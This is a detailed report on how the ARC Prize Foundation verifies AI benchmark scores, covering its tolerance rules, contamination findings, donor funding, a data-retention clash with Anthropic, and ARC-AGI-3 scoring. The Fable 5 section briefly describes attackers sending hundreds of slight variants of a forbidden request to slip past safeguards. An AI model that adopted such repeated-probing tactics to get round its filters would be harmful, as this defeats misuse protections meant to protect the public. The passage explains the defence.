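ARC Prize discussed the findings with Wang and colleagues, who explained the design's most unusual feature, the use of task IDs instead of examples. They said that in earlier versions, showing the model a task's examples had worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but IDs had worked much better on ARC itself, where data are scarce. ARC Prize didn't repeat this comparison. Wang and colleagues also said that switching to examples would be a complex engineering problem. They were working on separating training from testing so that they could enter HRM in the 2025 competition.

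Because HRM relies on puzzle IDs instead of taking the examples directly as input, it needs further training for every new set of puzzles. A model that took the examples directly could attempt a new puzzle immediately. The questions ARC Prize left open include how much the ID embedding contributes to the score and whether a finished HRM can be adapted to new data.

Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified HRM further in the Tiny Recursive Model. It replaces HRM's two modules with one smaller network and keeps the repeated refinement, which is roughly the design one would choose based on the ablations. Chollet and colleagues called the refinement loop the theme of the year in their review of the 2025 competition.

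The foundation could run ablations on HRM because Sapient had released the full code, including the training procedure and the test. The foundation then published its own modified version so that others could repeat the ablations. Outsiders had Qwen3's finished weights from the start, but the model card left out the details of the test that produced the disputed score. The foundation later adopted formal rules for how far a reported score may differ from its own.

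## November 2025 to mid-2026: formal rules for verified scores

On 4 November 2025 the foundation announced ARC Prize Verified, a formal programme for its re-runs (ARC Prize, 2025). It had tested selected models on hidden tasks from the beginning, but by then companies were quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches and, according to ARC Prize, some start-ups were using them to raise money. These scores came from different task sets and prompts, so readers could not compare them. Under the programme, only scores that the foundation obtains on hidden tasks count as verified, and only the makers of a system with such a score may display the badge beside it.

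### A verification, step by step

For a commercial model, the procedure is short. The foundation chooses the model, writes a file with its name, reasoning levels and token limits, and runs its own test software. Developers who build a system of their own, often around someone else's model, have to go through more steps, which ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes:

1. **Selection.** The developer posts the system and its public score on the Community Leaderboard. The foundation verifies nothing there by default. Its board picks out exceptional claims and asks an academic panel for a second opinion when it needs one. The system must be open source, which means that everything needed to run it is public and not just the weights.
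2. **Code audit.** The foundation reads the code to make sure that it doesn't record the tasks or send them to an unknown service.
3. **The run.** The developer supplies a Kaggle notebook that starts with one click. The foundation replaces the public tasks with the semi-private ones and starts it. The run has to finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, including fees for commercial models.
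4. **Comparison.** The foundation compares the new score with the system's public score, and accepts it if the two are close enough.
5. **Publication.** The score can then go on the Verified Leaderboard, and the foundation may reimburse the developer up to $2,500 for a new high score.

Commercial models must come from a trusted company, and a company that sells access to its models must earn more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that a company with many paying customers needs models that work well in general, which should discourage it from overfitting to a benchmark. This is only partly convincing, because a high ARC-AGI score is also good advertising. The rule also keeps small labs from putting models that nobody can inspect on the leaderboard, though they can still submit open-source systems, as Sapient could with HRM.

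Every company whose model the foundation tests must agree to zero data retention, which means the company may not keep the prompts or the model's answers. The foundation runs each test once. This is cheaper than averaging several runs and exposes the hidden tasks less, but a lucky or unlucky result stays on the leaderboard. The $10,000 cap works out at about $83 for each of the 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The foundation publishes a score within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of the end of the test if the model is already public. Donors can't ask for a longer delay.

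Commercial models get no tools by default. The foundation is especially firm about web search, because a model that searched for a hidden puzzle would send the puzzle's contents to the web. Submitted systems, however, may use the internet and call other companies' models. Two verified scores on the same hidden tasks can therefore come from very different harnesses.

The foundation has sometimes exceeded its own limits. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported on 1 June that testing Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 semi-private games cost more than $10,000, and that the foundation then decided to set a maximum for each game. At the highest reasoning effort, the model couldn't finish the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks because the connection to Anthropic's servers kept timing out, the same problem the foundation had with o3 at high effort a year earlier. The foundation left that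 score out and gave the reason, as its policy now requires.

The foundation also changed its prompt for ARC-AGI-3 that day. OpenAI's and Google's models had been replying with only their next move, which left them no notes for later turns. The new prompt stated explicitly that what models wrote would be carried forward. The foundation decided not to re-test the six models it had already run, which would have cost about $40,000. Their scores are still verified, but they come from a slightly different configuration than the later ones. Leaderboard readers who didn't see the announcement would have no obvious way to know this.

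### How close the two scores have to be

The foundation accepts a submitted system's score if the difference between its public and semi-private scores stays within these limits:

| | Largest accepted difference | Set on which the foundation expects higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Neither |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-private |

The limit for ARC-AGI-2 is much too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If the two sets are independent samples and a system has a true accuracy of 50% on both, with no overfitting, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The limit is less than half of that, so the system would exceed it by chance about 64% of the time. At a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, and the system would still exceed the limit by chance about 29% of the time.

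These figures are somewhat too high because the foundation matched the sets for difficulty, but matching doesn't remove the randomness in a model's own answers. Even if both sets had exactly the same mix of tasks, a model that averages 50%, solving a third of the tasks half the time and giving consistent results on the rest, would break the 3-point limit a little over 40% of the time. For a model that averages 95%, always solving 108 tasks and solving the other 12 half the time, the figure is about 15%. The true rates probably lie between these figures and the earlier ones for independent sets, because the foundation matched the tasks on how hard they are for people, and the same tasks aren't always hard for models.

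The foundation's results for Claude Opus 5 show how arbitrary the limit can be. The foundation doesn't apply the limit to commercial models it tests itself, but the scores allow the same comparison. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks at maximum effort and 88.3% at high effort. The page also marks which public tasks the model solved, and these add up to 114 of 120 (95%) at maximum effort and 109 (90.8%) at high effort. The public scores are therefore higher by 4.6 and 2.5 points. An outside submission with these scores would have failed the comparison at maximum effort and passed at high effort, although even the larger difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

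A sensible limit would depend on the score. For independent sets of 120 tasks, a limit that a system would exceed by chance only 5% of the time would be about 13 points for a system scoring near 50% and 5.5 points for one near 95%. But a wide limit also allows more overfitting, and a system that is truly 8 points worse on hidden tasks would usually pass a 13-point limit. With so few tasks, no limit can both reliably accept systems that haven't overfit and detect moderate overfitting, so the foundation would need more hidden tasks to do better.

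The 10-point limit for ARC-AGI-1 looks more reasonable. With 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, a system that scores 50% would exceed it by chance about 7% of the time if the sets were equally hard. But the foundation knows that the public tasks are easier. If they are 6 points easier for a given system, about the median drop in the survey of published results, an honest submission would fail about 24% of the time.

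For ARC-AGI-3, the limit barely tested anything in the first half of 2026, because a system that scores below 15% on both sets passes automatically, and every verified model was below 15% until late July. The foundation has also given opposite accounts of which set is harder. In June it explained Opus 4.8's 4.9% on the public games, compared with about 1.5% on the hidden ones, by saying that it had designed the public games to be easier. In the current policy, which mentions a model from September 2026, it calls them harder. It may have changed its mind as more results came in, but the policy doesn't explain the difference. The direction matters because a higher public score is normal if the public games are easier, but a warning sign if they are harder.

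### Poetiq's 61% and 54%

The best-known early case was Poetiq, a small AI company that uses other companies' models instead of training its own large model. Its software prompts those models to solve a puzzle, gives them feedback on the result and has them try again, and it automatically determines when to stop. Chollet and colleagues call this repeated improvement on a single task a refinement loop.

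In November 2025 Poetiq reported record results on ARC-AGI-2, measured on the public tasks. Aigazine's *Poetiq scores 54% on ARC-AGI-2, beats Alphabet's Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives the public score as 61%. The ARC Prize Foundation then ran the system on the semi-private tasks and verified 54%, at about $30 per task. In its review of the year, it listed this as the best verified result for a refinement system. The best commercial model without a refinement system, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model used in the verified version of Poetiq's system, scored 31% alone at $0.81 per task.

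The main point of the claim therefore held. Poetiq's software raised the score of an existing model by more than 20 points on puzzles that neither Poetiq nor, as far as anyone knows, Google had seen. It also made each puzzle almost 40 times as expensive, so "Poetiq beats Gemini 3 Pro" compares results obtained with very different amounts of computing.

The drop from 61% to 54% is more than twice the 3 points the current policy allows, so under that policy the foundation should have rejected the score. But the drop is only 1.1 standard errors. A system equally good at both sets would show a difference this large about a quarter of the time, so the foundation was right to accept the score by any ordinary statistical standard. The policy doesn't date its limits, and the 3-point rule may be newer than the verification, but the same page recommends Poetiq's submission as an example for other developers.

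Some of the drop could still be real. Aigazine describes the system as a combination of Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whereas ARC Prize names only Gemini 3 Pro. If the 61% came from a version that used both models, the two tests used different configurations. The models' training data may also have included some of the public puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq itself had noticed that many underlying models do significantly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. Software that relies on such a model would tend to show the same drop.

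In December Poetiq reported a new score of 75% on the public tasks, after switching to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. Its earlier 61% was on the same tasks, so the new score was good evidence that the system had improved. It was poor evidence of what the verified score would be. Much of the 21-point difference between the new score and the verified 54% may come from the change of task set. If the new version lost 7 points on hidden tasks, as the old one had, it would score 68%. Even a system with no overfitting could score anywhere from about 64% to 86% on the hidden set by chance.

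### A model that knew the colours

The same review of 2025 contains a finding that bears on every verified score. Models receive the grids as rows of digits, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that uses more computation on each problem, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours that ARC-AGI's own viewer uses.

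The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone assigning ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these right about once in 90 tries, and magenta is not an obvious colour to guess. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained enough ARC material for it to recognise the puzzles from the format of the numbers alone.

How much this matters depends on what the material was. The colour code appears in the public repository, in the code of contest entries and in many papers and blog posts, so a model could learn it without training on any puzzles. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help much by itself, because the rules of the puzzles rarely depend on the names of the colours. But a model that has read this much about ARC-AGI has probably also seen many of the public tasks with their answers, and some of the hundreds of thousands of artificial ones. The finding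 doesn't suggest that the model had seen the hidden tasks.

But hiding a task only prevents a model from memorising that particular task. If the hidden puzzles are similar in kind to the public ones, a model trained on many public and artificial puzzles will be better at the hidden ones too. ARC Prize regards this as a new form of overfitting and believes that it helps models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not determine how much it helps or whether the companies train on such material deliberately. Under Chollet's definition, a score that took so much practice would count for less, but the leaderboard does not adjust for this.

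Comparing public and hidden scores can't reveal the problem, because practice with the genre raises both. A model could gain 20 points on each set without widening the gap between them. A small gap is a reason to accept an individual score, but the foundation also watches how the gap changes over time. It expects models to do better on public tasks, so a gap that shrinks over the years may mean that the hidden tasks are leaking. When both scores are close to 100%, the gap has to be small, so it is no reason to accept the score or to suspect a leak.

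Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols could measure part of the effect. Each puzzle's rule would stay the same, but a model that relied on recognising the ARC format should do worse. The model would still benefit from practice with typical ARC rules, so the test would give only a lower limit on the effect. Changing the benchmark's format, as the foundation did with ARC-AGI-3, is a more thorough remedy.

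### Who pays for the tests

When the foundation announced the programme, it also said that five AI labs had become donors. Until then its money had come from its founders and other individuals. According to ARC Prize, the labs' donations would pay for more and better games for ARC-AGI-3, the technical systems to run them, and work with researchers. The labs were therefore helping to pay for a test on which the foundation would later compare them. The same announcement made the foundation the sole judge of which scores count as official.

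This could bias the foundation's many discretionary decisions, though it seems unlikely to lead to outright falsification of a score. The foundation decides which models to test, at which reasoning levels and how soon, and it can change its selection criteria at any time. To please a donor, it could test a strong model promptly and a weak one late or never, while still publishing only correct scores. It has to be selective because it is small and each test exposes the hidden tasks a little more, but that makes favouritism hard to detect from outside. There is no public evidence that favouritism has occurred.

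The foundation replies that no donor influences what it tests, how or when. It discloses its donors, including those that give free use of their models instead of money. Labs that donate have accepted the same testing policy as everyone else. Board members and staff must disclose any shares in a lab and any advisory role or past or future job there, and must stay out of decisions about that lab. If someone manipulates a result, the foundation can remove it, announce the removal and bar them from future tests.

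It also has an independent academic panel. Four professors joined at the start: Todd Gureckis, a psychologist at New York University, the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck and Vishal Misra, and Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell's membership is a good sign because she had publicly questioned whether o3's first high scores were in the spirit of the test. The policy no longer lists Van den Broeck, leaving three members. In 2025 ARC Prize wrote that the panel would audit the verification process. It now says the panel gives a high-level review of the policy and methods but does not review every individual result.

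That is a limitation, because a panel of this kind can notice a bad rule but will usually miss a wrong score. Other outsiders can't easily check the verified scores either. The foundation publishes its test software and, for the public tasks of the first two versions, the models' answers, so anyone can check those scores or repeat the test. But the verified scores, which matter most, come from tasks that nobody else may see, so they require the most trust in the foundation. Some of this is unavoidable because the tasks are secret. A panel member could still repeat a few randomly chosen hidden runs each year without making any task public. At $10,000 or less per run, this would cost little relative to the credibility it would add to the programme.

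### Claude Fable 5 and the 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this applied on every platform that offered the models, even to organisations that had previously had zero-retention agreements. The foundation therefore could not test Fable 5 without breaking its own rule against data retention.

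Anthropic's reason was misuse. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards, mainly for computer security and biology. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the company deletes each prompt right after answering it, every attempt looks like an isolated question.

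The foundation declined to run its verified tests, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Other testers with confidential questions also withheld them.

The practical danger to the hidden tasks was probably small. Anthropic said that by default its staff could not read stored conversations. Only a few approved reviewers could, for instance after an automatic system had flagged something as harmful, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each case. The company deleted conversations after 30 days, except for flagged material and data the law required it to keep. The hidden tasks are puzzles made of coloured squares, which seem unlikely to be flagged as harmful.

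The foundation still had good reason to refuse. It uses the same hidden tasks for every company, so one leak would damage all later comparisons. If it had accepted Anthropic's assurances, it would have struggled to refuse the next company that wanted to keep the data under weaker controls. The refusal is also some evidence of the foundation's independence, because it gave up an early score for one of the year's most prominent models.

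Testers who did go ahead had trouble knowing what they had tested, because Anthropic's filters screened each prompt and the model refused the flagged ones or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published its results both ways. On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. Both scores are accurate. ARC-AGI puzzles are unlikely to set off filters for biology or computer security, so the foundation would probably have had less trouble with the filters than with the stored data. Further testing was soon put on hold for another reason, when Anthropic withdrew its newest models.

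The foundation eventually got its scores, and its results table now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry carries the model's release date, 9 June, so it doesn't show when the test took place. The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in late July that ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the foundation had tested at least one of them by then.

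Neither side appears to have explained publicly how they settled the matter. The foundation still says it requires zero retention from every company it tests, and Anthropic's published rule has no exception for testers. These statements conflict in the case of the Fable 5 test, unless Anthropic made a private exception or changed its terms before the foundation ran it. A private exception seems most likely and would be harmless. But the 30-day deadline for publishing a score starts only once a test has finished or the model has come out, and no comparable rule requires the foundation to explain why a test was late or what changed to make it possible, though a sentence beside the score would have been enough.

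## March 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and the measurement of efficient learning

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, replacing grid puzzles with small video games. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people finished every game, but the 0.26% is a score for efficient play. An average person wouldn't have come close to 100% on that scale either.

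### From puzzles to games

In a grid puzzle, the solver gets all the information at once and only has to work out the rule. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four abilities. Exploration means getting information by trying things out. Modelling, which the puzzles already tested, means using the results to form an idea of how the game works and predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for, because nobody tells the player what counts as winning. Planning and execution means finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

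Games also let testers measure experience. Chollet's 2019 formula gives a system less credit the more experience it needs, but everyone who attempts a puzzle gets the same few example pairs. In a game, players decide how much to explore before committing to a strategy, and a tester can count their actions. Chollet and colleagues expected this to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. However, the count covers only experience within the game and leaves out everything a model learned in training.

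The foundation also wanted to make practice less useful, because it believed that models had become better at the hidden puzzles by training on similar ones, which a model can create, solve and check by the million. It therefore made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones and published only 25 of the 135 games. Of the rest, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. Most ARC-AGI-2 tasks, by contrast, are public.

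A preview in July 2025 had shown that counting actions was necessary. The foundation published three games and held a competition on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledges that programs could beat some of these games by something close to random search. The winning program learned little more than which actions would change the picture and completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions.

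In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) used a program that did no learning. It kept a map of every screen it had reached and always headed for the nearest action it hadn't tried. It completed 12 hidden levels in the official evaluation but a median of 16 in their own runs. They traced the difference to a bug in the submitted version, which didn't record actions that restarted a level and so could repeat the same one endlessly.

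### What the system receives

At each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something on the screen moves. It also receives the set of available actions, which can include up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. The foundation's prompt begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain the rules, what the keys do or what winning involves. The game waits for each action, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

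Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As in the puzzles, the designers could assume only core knowledge. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and gave the games four-character names that revealed nothing about them. They also checked for games that were too similar. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

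To prevent random search from solving the games, the foundation had programs play each game at random for up to a million steps, and required that they never beat a level after the first. Random play may still beat the first level. In the public game ls20, it does so about once in 355 attempts.

### One game, level by level

In ls20, the player uses four arrow keys to move around a map while carrying a symbol. The exit shows another symbol and opens only when the two match. Touching a marker on the map changes the carried symbol. Every move uses energy, and the level restarts when it runs out.

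A new player knows none of this. Pressing the keys shows which object on the screen moves (exploration). Touching the marker shows that it changes the symbol (modelling). The similar symbol at the exit suggests that the two should match (goal-setting). The player then needs a route that passes the marker and reaches the exit in time (planning). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that people need about 10 actions for the first level.

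The second level adds refuelling stations. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test agent that assumed it could reuse a station, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy. From the third level, the symbol's colour has to match too. On the fifth, the marker that rotates the symbol moves around, so the player has to time the contact. In the preview version, the last level showed only part of the map.

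### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The ARC-AGI-3 score, RHAE, compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions that any first-time player had needed. If *h* is the baseline and *a* the system's number of actions, the technical report gives this formula for a level that the system completes:

level score *S* = [min(1, *h*/*a*)]²

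A level that the system doesn't complete scores 0. In a game with *n* levels, level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on:

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The total score is the plain average of the game scores. (The report sets *n* at 5, although its own design rules require at least six levels.)

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level, a system that also needs 10 scores 100%. One that needs 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The 1% is the foundation's own example, but it couldn't occur in an official test because, to save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times as many actions as a person. It would stop this one after 50 actions, and the system would score 0. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.

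Suppose a system plays a six-level game. It matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two, and gets stuck on the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 21, or 22.6%, although it completed two-thirds of the levels.

The foundation squares the ratio to discourage trial and error. Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. Later levels count more because they require a fuller understanding of the game, while luck can be enough to pass the first. The cap at 1 prevents a single shortcut from dominating the result. For example, a system that finished a 20-action level in 2 actions would have an uncapped ratio of 10.

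RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time before each one, so RHAE doesn't measure computing effort. The leaderboard shows the cost separately.

### The human study

To set the baselines, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco several times a week. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They played each game once, and their only instructions were the prompt and the list of actions that the models also got. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The technical report counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants and doesn't explain the difference.

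About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise the developers revised or dropped it. The human score is therefore 100% by design, as it was for ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation's published results for the 25 public games show how difficult the games are for one person. Players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of r11l finished it, compared with six of 13 for ls20 and two of 14 for bp35. The 42% may be slightly high, because the foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games and abandoned the harder ones. It thought these people had misunderstood the bonus.

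### Launch scores and 160 replays

At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37% on the semi-private games, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.26%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0%. Over 55 games, 0.37% is equivalent to a fifth of the full score for one game. A model could get this score by matching the human baseline on the first level of four or five games and completing nothing else.

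On 1 May 2026 the foundation reported that the next models also scored below 1%, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tried to find out why they failed. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays. A person then checked the findings, in which three patterns stood out.

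The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a picture. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container and which one poured the paint, but it never connected the two facts.

Models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and scored 0%. In other cases, models took the game for Tetris, Pong or Frogger and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

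In other cases a model completed a level without correctly interpreting its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept relying on that assumption and never recovered.

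The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but moved on to others without making a plan.

These replays are more informative than the scores, but the evidence has gaps. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation analysed a separate run in which it asked the model for more explanation. The foundation didn't sort human replays in the same way, so nobody knows how often people make these mistakes before they recover. The foundation's harness may also have caused some of the forgetting, since OpenAI later found that it discarded the models' private reasoning after every action.

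### A new baseline after three weeks

On 14 April 2026, 20 days after the launch, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* used the new definition when it described the baseline as a median in September.

ARC Prize gave two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. And a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the cap allowed no extra credit on the good levels to make up for the bad one. The foundation therefore also raised the cap for each level from 1 to 1.15:

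level score *S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A system reaches the new cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. If it does so on every level of a six-level game except the fourth, where it scores 25%, its game score is 97.9%, compared with 85.7% under the old cap. The extra credit can't make up for unfinished levels. A system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

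"Median" needs some explanation, because people who failed a level don't count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the median of those who completed it and, if their number is even, the slower of the two in the middle. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for such games, describes the baseline in the same way. The effect of the change depends on how many people completed the level:

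| Players who completed the level | Baseline at launch | Baseline since April |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2nd best | 2nd best |
| 4 or 5 | 2nd best | 3rd best |
| 10 | 2nd best | 6th best |

The new rule is much more lenient on easy levels but changes nothing on the hardest ones. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, which counts the most. In bp35, only two of the 14 people who tried got that far, and the baseline for the last level comes from the slower of the two. ARC Prize's phrase "the median tested human" in the September post is therefore misleading.

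The foundation estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is a small change for a person, but it would have more than doubled the launch models' scores if it had applied to them in full.

### How low is a low score?

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that human and AI results weren't on the same scale, because the foundation had counted how many games people could finish but scored AI systems on how efficiently they played. In *momom2's shortform*, forum user momom2 made an early estimate of how people would score on the AI scale, reading a range of 40 to 80% off the foundation's charts. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the published game logs to estimate that the average participant would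 score 48%.

The human score of 48% is plausible, because people finished 42% of their attempts and got partial credit for some of the rest. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human score, since its own models had done badly, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the logs. The comparison at launch should therefore have been roughly 48% to 0.4%, not 100% to 0.4%. That gap is smaller but still enormous. People might also score lower on the hidden games if these are harder.

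The formula also greatly reduces the score for partial success. Opus 4.7 completed one of the seven levels of ka59, or 14%, but its official score for the game was 2.04%. That score and the model's 37 actions imply a baseline of about 28 actions. Without squaring, and with equal weight for every level, the model would have scored 10.8%. momom2 objects that a scale like this provides little information about systems well below human level, and that the baselines are noisy. Both points are fair, as some baselines depend on a single person's performance.

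Very different systems can also get similar scores. One that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. Another that plays the first three levels of a six-level game perfectly and then gets stuck scores 28.6%. The second ranks higher, although only the first has learned the whole game. In the preview competition, the foundation avoided this confusion by listing the number of completed levels beside each score.

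The foundation's case for measuring efficiency is still good. Without that measure, the random-search programs of 2025 would have looked like the best learners. Under an early version of the scoring, an entry that used a language model scored 8.04% for completing 5 levels in about 12,000 actions, while Rudakov and colleagues scored 3.64% for completing 12 levels in about 278,000. The case for squaring is weaker, because the limit of five times the human number of actions already stops most brute force.

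Critics also doubt that the games test only reasoning. People saw a coloured picture, while the models received the grid as text. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote programs for two of the preview games and found that 80% of the code dealt with interpreting the picture. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 as numbers and as an image. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions with the numbers but solved the level in 12 to 24 with the image. This was a single trial on one easy level, so it shows that the format can matter but not how much it lowered the official scores. The foundation replies that models have solved some games through the same text interface with a specially written harness.

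The designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems for a long time, because a system might need far more exploration even in games it could finish. By September, some models were using fewer actions than the human baseline, and ARC Prize had found that a leading model either failed to understand a game or understood it and played about as efficiently as a person. If that holds generally, squaring matters less than the critics feared, because few systems that finish a game would use enough extra actions to lose much credit.

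## July to December 2026: the dispute over how to run ARC-AGI-3

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, but it did badly on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation verified a score of 7.8% on the semi-private set, and the model scored 13.3% on the public set. On 29 July OpenAI reported that the same model scored 38.3% on the public set with changes to two settings that control what it remembers from one move to the next.

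### What the model could remember

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply. In the foundation's harness, each reply contained the next action and sometimes a short note. The harness kept the replies but deleted the private reasoning, so before every action the model had to work out the game again from its earlier moves and any notes.

The harness also limited the length of that record by dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 cells, or 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so the limit leaves room for about 42 screens. That covers fewer than 42 moves when some moves produce several screens. In ls20, the game with the carried symbol, the human baseline is 776 actions for seven levels, or about 111 per level. A model that matched this baseline would therefore lose the beginning of a typical level before finishing it.

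Suppose a model playing ls20 works out on its tenth action that a marker on the map rotates the symbol. If this idea appears only in its private reasoning, the model loses it by the eleventh action. If the model writes it down, it can read the note for about 40 more moves, or longer if it copies the note into a later reply. Before the foundation changed its prompt in June, OpenAI's models had often written no notes. Even when a model does write a note, it is much shorter than the reasoning behind it.

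OpenAI ran the games through its Responses API, the newer of two interfaces through which outside software can use its models, and switched on two settings. Retained reasoning gives the model its earlier private reasoning back with each request, and compaction replaces the old part of a long conversation with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time on each move and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

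OpenAI gave a score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The company also had an interest in a higher score, and no outsider had checked this one. But the explanation is plausible, because even a model that learns well will score low on a test of learning from experience if its conclusions keep being deleted. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

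### 38.3% against 30.2%

Five days before OpenAI's post, Claude Opus 5 had set a verified record of 30.2%. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compares the two results, but OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the 25 public games and Anthropic's 30.2% from the 55 semi-private ones. OpenAI also used its maximum effort setting, while ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort.

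GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the public games are easier. ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder, which would make this comparison unfair to OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored higher on the public games (4.9% versus 1.5%), as did the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra (2.3% versus 0.8%) in figures that Zeng and colleagues collected. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the family, scored about zero on both.

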